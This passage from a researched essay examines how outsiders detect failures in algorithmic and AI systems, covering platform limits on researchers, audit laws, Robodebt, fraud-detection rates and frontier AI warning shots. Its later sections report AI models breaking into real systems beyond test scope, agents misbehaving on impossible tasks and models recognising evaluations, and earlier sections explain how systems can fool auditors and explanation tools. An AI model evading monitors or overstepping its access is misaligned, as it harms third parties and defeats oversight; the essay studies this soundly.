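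Some precautions would weaken the assessment. Reuters' sources said the companies had discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Staff may be less candid with a colleague watching, particularly at OpenAI after it dismissed three safety researchers. Observers could also learn how the tests work, whereas Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that stop the company from seeing or influencing the tests. A ban on working at two developers would protect secrets, but few organisations can do this work, and evaluators who see only one company are less likely to notice if its safeguards lag behind a rival's.

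## How companies restrict outside scrutiny and adapt to it

AI developers usually negotiate with embedded evaluators before testing begins. Social media companies have often faced outsiders who were already collecting data, and some responded by cutting off their access or suing them. These disputes matter for AI audits because a chatbot's terms of use can give its developer much the same power over independent testers.

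### Closed accounts, a closed tool and a lawsuit

In 2020, researchers at New York University started the Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. This gave outsiders a way to check the public archive of political adverts that Facebook already had, which gave little detail on targeting and could include only adverts that the company had recognised as political.

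On 3 August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, wrote for the company that the project had collected data by unauthorised means and that Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, issued the order after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had harvested people's data. Facebook also said the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*.

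Facebook's privacy argument was weak in this case, although the company had reason to be careful after paying a $5 billion fine over a researcher's app. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* points out that the extension took data without consent only from advertisers, whose adverts were already public. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2021) wrote in a letter that independent researchers had confirmed the extension collected nothing outside the frame of the advert.

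Two days after Facebook disabled the NYU researchers' accounts, the FTC also rejected the company's legal argument. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) told Mark Zuckerberg that the FTC's order had not required Facebook to act, which the company had by then admitted. The order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. But the letter did not make Facebook restore the accounts, and the company could still rely on its terms of service, which banned automated collection. The suspension also cut the team off from Facebook's official advert data and from CrowdTangle, another research tool. Laura Edelson, the lead researcher, said in Washington Square News' *Facebook disables accounts used by NYU political advertising researchers* (2021), "Facebook should not have veto power over who is allowed to study them."

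CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta (formerly Facebook), let researchers and journalists follow how public posts spread. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. More than 50,000 people had signed letters and petitions asking the company to delay or reconsider, according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024).

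Meta said in Engadget's *EU regulators question Meta about the shutdown of CrowdTangle* (2024) that CrowdTangle "did not provide a complete picture" of its platforms. The journalist Kevin Roose said in Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future* that the tool's "only sin was being too useful". Meta's criticism was reasonable. CrowdTangle counted reactions, comments and shares but not views, so a post that started arguments could look more widely seen than it was. The replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes views, but researchers have to apply for access. heise online's *Final end* notes that most media companies are unlikely to qualify because they are not non-profits. Academics may therefore have gained some better data while most newsrooms lost access.

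In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had accused it of leaving up hateful posts. X argued that the group had broken its terms by automatically collecting (scraping) posts, and had used another organisation's login to reach data held by an analytics firm. X wanted compensation for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*.

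The losses X claimed came mostly from what the group had published, but X had not sued for defamation, which would have required showing that the reports were false. The Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the court not to let companies use contract claims to punish criticism (*Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*). The ruling did not make scraping lawful in general. A company might do better if it could show that the collection itself had caused losses, for example by overloading its servers.

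Winning such a case can still be expensive. X also sued Media Matters in the United States, Ireland and Singapore after the watchdog found major brands' adverts beside pro-Nazi posts. X objected that the group had set up an unrepresentative account and refreshed the page until such pairings appeared. If so, the criticism is fair, because the test showed that the pairings could happen but not that they were common. In December 2025, an appeals court let the foreign cases continue because Media Matters had waited too long to challenge them. By then the group said it had spent millions of dollars on the litigation (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025), a sum few university labs or local newspapers could afford.

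### The right to test and the right to data

For years, American researchers also risked criminal charges. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 bans accessing a computer without authorisation, and prosecutors had sometimes argued that breaking a website's terms of use counted as unauthorised access. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test for discrimination. The sites' terms banned false profiles, so the two researchers challenged the law in court.

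In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Because this meant the planned research was not a crime, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether breaching a contract's limits on access can ever violate it. The risk of prosecution for this kind of test is now low, but a company can still close the tester's accounts or sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn won a contract claim against the data firm hiQ after failing to use the Act to stop its scraping.

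European law goes further by requiring companies to provide data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population. It offers two routes:

- Researchers, including those at non-profits, can get access to data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts.
- "Vetted" researchers can request internal data. They apply to a national regulator, and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. This route opened on 29 October 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

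Under both routes, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or children. A company can ask the regulator to change a request for internal data if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The regulator then decides, whereas Facebook made that decision itself in the NYU case.

In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for restricting researchers' access to data. Pingen reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the Commission objected to X's obstructive application process and to its terms of service, which banned independent collection of public data. A contract term like the one Facebook used against NYU can therefore breach EU law when it restricts eligible research on the largest platforms.

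Enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and did not accept the company's compliance plan until July 2026. X then had six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). X is also challenging the fine in court, and the US government has said it will join the challenge, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

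In October 2025, the European Commission announced similar provisional findings against TikTok and Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to SCL, the companies' procedures often left researchers with "partial or unreliable data". Meta disputed this. On 30 November 2026, Meta settled other parts of the case by promising to make illegal content easier to report and moderation decisions easier to appeal, but the findings on researchers' access remain unresolved (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). The Commission is also still investigating Meta's lack of a real-time election-monitoring tool for outsiders (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026), more than two years after CrowdTangle closed.

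The EU's Digital Services Act now also covers ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) explains that ChatGPT is listed as a search engine because it includes search functions and the Act has no category for large AI services. How much of its behaviour researchers may study is therefore open to dispute. The designation is unlikely to help anyone examine models that a company uses only internally, because those models have no public users to count.

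### A safe harbour for testing AI

Security researchers have long had some protection from restrictive terms of use, because many companies promise not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith and report them privately. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed extending this protection to AI research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), after reviewing the policies of seven developers. Testing whether a chatbot will produce dangerous or hateful material usually means asking it to, which an automated filter can't distinguish from misuse. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films.

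The paper proposes a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows disclosure rules. The technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Because anybody could claim to be a researcher, the paper suggests that universities or other independent bodies vet applicants, or that companies offer a proper appeal to people they suspend. More than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

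*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, adds a proposal for handling the results. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared centre that passes reports to every affected developer. The centre would help because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models.

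Companies have adopted only some of this. OpenAI responded to a draft of the 2024 paper by extending its legal promise to "academic model safety research", and Cohere allowed stress tests of its models but made no explicit legal promise. Most developers' promises at the time covered only conventional security flaws. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research that its customers can adopt.

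The US government protects outside research on AI less than it protects security research. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the computer fraud law, but it is less clear whether a test for racial bias qualifies. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt research on AI bias and trustworthiness from a ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. That control also limits the protection a voluntary safe harbour offers, because the company that grants it can usually change its terms.

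### Passing the audit without fixing the system

Companies can also allow an audit and adapt to it. The mildest form is to fix only what the auditors measured, as some makers of face-analysis software may have done after Gender Shades. A company might do this without intending to deceive, because the published fault is the one its engineers know about.

A company can also design its system to treat inspectors differently from other users. In 2017, *The New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers operating illegally. The app showed these officials cars that did not exist, and drivers cancelled their rides. Uber said the program also protected drivers from people who meant them harm.

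An algorithm could pass a fairness audit in the same way. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. An auditor submits 1,000 applications from each group, and the lender's software detects the auditor's account and approves 200 of the 600 group B applications it would normally refuse. The auditor finds a 60% approval rate for both groups, while real applicants get the same decisions as before.

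An auditor could expose the trick with records of real decisions, but not with more queries from the same account. If the auditor finds 20 real applicants from group B at random and resubmits their applications, each has a 20% chance of getting an answer that differs from the lender's original one, so the chance of at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. This works only if the lender has not changed its model in the meantime and cannot tell which applicants the auditor has found.

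Software may be able to mislead auditors without recognising their accounts. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), using ProPublica's COMPAS data. LIME and SHAP estimate which factors drove a model's decision by varying the input slightly and watching how the output changes. Many of the varied inputs do not look like real people, so the researchers built a model that decided by race alone when an input looked real and by an irrelevant factor when it looked artificial. LIME ranked race as the most important factor for every defendant when the model was openly biased, but for none when the bias was disguised. SHAP was harder to fool. The experiment shows that such a disguise is possible, but it does not show that any company has used one.

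A company can affect a study's results without meaning to. When Meta ran an experiment comparing chronological feeds with its usual ranking system around the 2020 election, it had emergency measures against misinformation in place. Bagchi and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by about a quarter while these measures were in force. The usual system may therefore have looked better in the experiment than it would have a few months later. Meta had announced some of the measures publicly, and there is no sign that it designed them to influence the study.

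### New York City's mandatory audits

A legal duty to hold audits doesn't solve the problem of access if companies can easily avoid it, as they can under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use automated tools to screen job applicants or staff for promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the people affected. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70.

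The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit does not have to check whether the tool picks people who do the job well. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. For example, if the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at a small employer, the ratio there is 0.60. If it selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at a larger employer, the pooled data show 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women selected, a ratio of 0.96.

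Most employers have not published even this much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, from fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

Outsiders can't tell how many of the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human decision. An employer that treats the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone. It also has a reason to decide this, because a published ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

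In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. That is weak evidence that employers were complying, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. Applicants who did know might have struggled to report it. When the state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, 75% of them did not reach the right department.

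## How long exposure takes and how much is never exposed

A fault does harm until somebody finds and fixes it. The exposure delay is the time from when the fault begins until the public learns of it. The repair delay is the time from exposure until somebody corrects the fault or withdraws the system. The table gives both delays for the main cases so far and for two government cases, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. Where nobody outside knows when a fault began, the table counts from the earliest date for which there is evidence of it, so the true exposure delay may be longer.

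| Case | Start | Exposed | Corrected | Exposure delay | Repair delay | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis (Gender Shades) | By May 2017 | February 2018 | By August 2018 | At least 9 months | Up to 6 months | True start unknown; IBM's gap only halved |
| COMPAS | By 2013 | May 2016 | No | At least 3 years | None to measure | Maker denies the fault |
| Impact Pro | By 2013 | 2019 | Unclear | About 6 years or more | Unknown | Maker tested a repair; release unconfirmed |
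| Epic's sepsis model | 2018 | June 2021 | 2022 | About 3 years | About 1 year | Many hospitals still had the old version in 2025 |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | 2017 | 2021 or 2023 | 2021 | 4 to 6 years | Little or none | Auditors warned of bias in 2021; reporters demonstrated it in 2023 |
| Facebook's feed ranking | January 2018 | September 2021 | Partly, from 2020 | 3 years 8 months | Unclear | No date for a full correction |
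| Meta's chatbot rules | Unknown | August 2025 | August 2025 | Unknown | Days | Meta removed only some passages |
| Flattering ChatGPT | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | Up to 3 days | About 2 days | Restored version was also too flattering |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 13 July 2026 | 5 days | None | Source public on 21 July; first signs in May |
| Agents on DseWiki | By June 2026 | September 2026 | Unclear | About 3 months | Unknown | End of the activity unclear |
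| Robodebt | 2015 | December 2016 | November 2019 | 1 to 2 years | 2 years 11 months | Full launch was in September 2016 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | By 2013 | August 2017 | Late 2019 | At least 4 years | Just over 2 years | Full scale emerged only in 2019 |

Among the 11 cases with a start date, the median delay before exposure is about three years. The delays were shortest for the flattering chatbot and the Hugging Face attack, where users or the victim could see the effects directly. Most faults that showed up only in the records of many people took years to expose. Repair depended more on whether the organisation accepted that anything was wrong, as the two government schemes show.

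### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but few automated failures have left such a full record of who knew what. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and averaged it over the fortnights in that period. If the result was higher than the income a person had declared, they had to explain the difference or repay the benefit.

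Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits and truthfully declares no income. Averaging spreads those earnings over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A false debt would have counted towards that target like a real one, at least until someone challenged it. By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had reviewed.

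Lawyers at the Department of Social Services gave the first warning in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official in the department behind the scheme had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the proposal was being prepared.

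The public learned of the problem soon after the full launch, when the scheme grew from a trial on about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. By December 2016 the press was reporting many false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had explained the flaw in averaging to the minister. The scheme continued for almost three more years.

One reason was a flawed outside review by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government and examined the scheme in early 2017. Officials eventually handed over the 2014 legal advice but falsely said that a later change to the scheme had resolved the legal problem. The anti-corruption commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this against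 their critics from then on.

Welfare recipients were also winning appeals. The Canberra Times reports that in 431 cases, going back to 2016, a tribunal was not satisfied that the debts were accurate. According to *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, first ruled against the scheme on 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman's report. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and the department corrected the individual debts while continuing to use averaging.

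Carney, quoted by the University of Sydney (2023), says that the government "gamed" the tribunal by never appealing against 220 rulings that the scheme was invalid, because an appeal would have made them public. The royal commission's overview is more cautious about the motive and says that the lack of publication made the rulings easier to ignore. Either way, a recipient with the same complaint could not easily learn that others had won.

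Two court cases in 2019 finally forced the government to get advice from its most senior legal adviser, who said that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important social security tribunal decisions and legally requiring officials to help the Ombudsman.

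### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. If it found an error, such as a missing signature, it could reclaim the whole year's allowance, which the parents had already spent. Officials had adopted this "all or nothing" rule themselves, and the courts upheld it until October 2019.

A self-learning model selected applications for extra checks, and the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The software was only part of the problem, because officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents at childcare agencies they suspected of fraud.

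The authority's budget made the harm hard to see, because a payment that officials had wrongly stopped could look like a success. From 2013 the authority received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recovered the cost each year by reducing incorrect payments, according to the parliamentary inquiry *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020).

Warnings began early here too, in August 2013, when officials at the social affairs ministry described full repayment as a harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules. Parents wrote to the minister over the following months. In late 2014 the tax authority itself suggested that parents who had not paid their own share of the childcare costs should repay only that share. But one ministry administered the allowance and another set the policy, and neither produced a concrete proposal for change.

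In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a civil servant, wrote an internal memo saying that the authority had stopped benefits illegally and should compensate some parents. Officials discussed it and did nothing. The memo became public about three years later, in 2020, after questions from members of parliament, according to Dutch News' *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024).

In August 2017, the National Ombudsman published a report on the authority's treatment of 232 families. The next month, the responsible minister's office told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. Officials believed the case was isolated and already dealt with, and for almost two years nobody established how many other families were in the same position.

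The government ended the all-or-nothing rule in late 2019 and resigned in January 2021. By then, the authority had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The inquiry did not establish that the scandal caused all these removals.

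Late exposure can also make compensation less accurate. NL Times (2026) reported, citing the newspaper NRC, that about 20,000 parents may have received compensation they were not entitled to. The government had believed its records of letters to parents were incomplete, so it accepted parents' word that they had not received a letter. The ministry said it could not determine the number without reassessing every file.

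### Why the table is misleading

The table includes only failures that somebody found. A failure that is never exposed has no exposure date, so it can't lengthen the average time to exposure, however much harm it does.

The short delays among the recent cases are also misleading, because a table compiled in December 2026 can include a fault that began in July 2025 only if it was exposed within 17 months. A fault that began the same month but takes six years to come out, as Impact Pro's did, can't be added until 2031. The frontier AI cases may look quick to expose partly because the slow ones are still missing. The recorded delays are real, but they can't show that exposure is getting faster.

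A better estimate needs a way to count failures that nobody has found. There is no good count for AI, but researchers have attempted one for corporate fraud.

### What corporate fraud suggests

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* Employees, the media and industry regulators played a larger part in exposing them than investors, auditors and the SEC did. Access to information and the prospect of a financial reward each made people significantly more likely to blow the whistle.

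Like the table, that study covered only frauds that had come out. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the same researchers, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many had stayed hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, and journalists and investors were looking for similar frauds.

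The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The November 2001 cutoff meant the companies could not have been reacting to the new scrutiny.

Suppose that a share f of the companies in each group was committing fraud, and that normal scrutiny catches a share c of it. If the extra scrutiny caught everything at Andersen's former clients, then

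share of other companies caught ÷ share of Andersen clients caught = (f × c) ÷ f = c.

The unknown amount of fraud cancels out when one detection rate is divided by the other. For example, if investigators had caught 2% of the other companies and 6% of the Andersen clients committing fraud, normal scrutiny would be catching a third of all fraud. The researchers' best estimate from the real data was also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%.

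The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, the estimate of c would be too low. The researchers found no sign of this on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. This result also suggests that the scrutiny uncovered additional cases rather than just bringing forward discoveries that would have happened anyway.

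The second assumption, that the scrutiny uncovered all the fraud, is almost certainly false. If it missed some, c is actually even lower, and the hidden share would be more than two-thirds.

A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as fraud. The best estimate combines 21 cases that auditors had detected with 168 corrections to published accounts, but a correction does not prove that anyone intended to deceive. Using SEC enforcement cases instead gives a detection rate of 52%, which still leaves about half of fraud undiscovered.

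The best-known figures on frauds that people commit against their own employers come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. External audits exposed no more than 3%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers provided about a third.

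The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the typical fraud involving false financial statements lasted 24. Five percent of all cases lasted more than five years. Frauds by owners and executives typically lasted 23 months, compared with eight months for those by ordinary staff. These figures cover only detected frauds, and ACFE acknowledges that they do not represent all fraud.

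### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison with company fraud works best when some staff already know about an AI system's fault, because one of them could send a tip. Even then, the ACFE figures are probably too optimistic. An employer usually wants to know if someone is stealing from it, whereas an AI company may lose money if a fault in its product becomes known.

The comparison with fraud is much weaker when nobody at the company knows about an AI fault, because the fault may have no culprit who could confess and no colleague who noticed it. Somebody has to commit a fraud, and in 89% of the ACFE cases the culprits took steps to conceal it.

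Listed companies also have to publish audited accounts, and investors who bet against a company can profit from finding false ones. Outsiders have far less to work with when they examine an AI system, particularly one that a company uses only internally. But millions of people can see a public chatbot's faults, and few frauds are that visible. Because of these differences, it would be wrong to assume that a third of AI failures come to light. The fraud research does show that most misconduct can stay hidden even where regular outside audits are required.

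A similar estimate for AI would require scrutiny to increase suddenly for some developers but not others, for reasons unrelated to how many faults they have. After the Hugging Face intrusion, outsiders searched the internet for other traces of rogue agents and soon found the German wiki. This fits the pattern after Enron, but there was no comparison group that would allow anyone to calculate a rate.

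### Two illustrative calculations

Both of these examples use invented numbers to show how someone could reason about hidden failures. Neither is an estimate for AI.

The first uses capture-recapture, a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. Suppose auditors find 40 faults in a set of AI systems and journalists, working independently, find 30, of which 12 are also on the auditors' list. The auditors have found 12 of the journalists' 30 faults, or 40%. If the journalists' faults are typical, the auditors have found about 40% of all faults, so the total is

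40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

Together the two groups have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, which leaves 42 that neither has seen.

Auditors and journalists read each other's work and often share sources, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With 20 faults in common, the estimated total would be only 60, with 10 unseen. Faults that are easy for everyone to find have the same effect. The estimate can also be too high if the two groups look in different places, as when auditors test public products and reporters rely on leaked documents. If neither group can find a certain kind of fault, the estimate leaves it out.

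The second example concerns time. Suppose half of all faults come to light within five years, somewhat longer than the middle delay in the table, and that the chance of exposure in any month stays the same for as long as a fault remains hidden. The chance of exposure within t years is then

1 − 2^(−t/5).

The chance of exposure is about 7% within six months, 13% within one year and 75% within ten. If the median time to exposure were 12 months, as in the ACFE cases, the chance within six months would be 29%.

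The 7% figure holds if every fault is eventually exposed. If only a third ever are, and the five-year median applies to those, the chance of exposure within six months falls to about 2%.

The chance that a real fault will be exposed changes over time. Robodebt became a scandal within months of its full launch because the number of letters had jumped, and ChatGPT's users noticed its flattery almost at once. But nobody can check a score that predicts reoffending over two years against full results until the two years are over.

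## Whether outside channels can catch dangerous failures in frontier AI

Australia's government could still repay the victims of Robodebt three years after the press exposed the scheme. A failure in a frontier AI system might not leave that option, for example if the system escaped its developer's control or helped someone to start a pandemic. People who are hopeful about outside channels expect somebody to notice the problem earlier, while it is still small. Their argument needs five premises:

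1. A dangerous fault shows itself in lesser ways first.
2. The signs reach someone outside the company, or an insider who is willing to speak.
3. That person can recognise the fault and prove it.
4. This happens before the harm becomes irreversible.
5. The developer or a government then acts.

If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). But a fault may produce more than one warning. If there were three, each with an independent 33% chance of leading to a correction, the chance of at least one correction would be about 70% (1 − 0.67³). These numbers are invented, and assuming independence is optimistic, since the same secrecy could block all three warnings. Still, much of the disagreement about outside channels is about how many chances there will be to correct a fault.

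### Whether small failures come first

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" to mean a public but non-catastrophic failure in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that there is now less reason to assume, as early arguments about AI safety often did, that no warning shots will occur, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven. A model may learn to break into computers before it can hide the break-in well.

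The attack on Hugging Face fits this description, and it was not the only case in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI has also described a model whose task was impossible because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure, and triggered a security alert.

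Small failures like these can help engineers work out what provokes the behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. About 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%.

Even well-known pessimists about AI expect some visible failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably wipe out humanity if anyone built it with current methods. They write in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, that any disaster clear enough to serve as a warning will almost certainly come from "a much dumber AI". They think a superintelligence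 would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a weaker system's failures show what a stronger one will do. A lack of failures is also hard to interpret. A well-behaved model may be safe or may be hiding its intentions, and even if it is safe, a slightly more capable successor may behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The premise that weaker systems' failures show what stronger ones will do has held up well for the reckless cheating of 2026, but nobody has been able to test it on a system with a reason to wait before misbehaving.

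### Signs that never leave the company

More than a billion people use AI, so some users will probably see even a very rare fault in a public product. A fault that affects one user in a million would affect about 1,000 in a billion. Some of them will probably post about it, as ChatGPT users did when it began to flatter them.

A model used only inside a company has no outside witnesses. Yet Anthropic judges in its risk report that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, is more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers' use.

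Incidents at Anthropic show that signs of a dangerous failure can go unnoticed for months. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling files to share with METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the real internet.

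Anthropic found the January break-in itself, but it might have taken longer if it had not been preparing to show its records to METR, an outside group. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The search found no other cases as severe. That is reassuring, although it depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by Claude. No outside group could have run a search of that size without the company's help.

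Evaluators who work with a company before a release see some information that the public can't, but often not much. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with API access and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A separate METR assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published the same week, used much more internal information.

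Insiders could fill some of the gap if they notice the fault, but this may become less likely as AI agents take over more of the work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimates that AI is already speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If agents write most of the code and other agents check it, there may be no employee who notices that something looks odd.

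### Models that suspect a test

An outsider who gets access still has to recognise the fault, and this is harder when a model has evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. On 2 December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are in a test.

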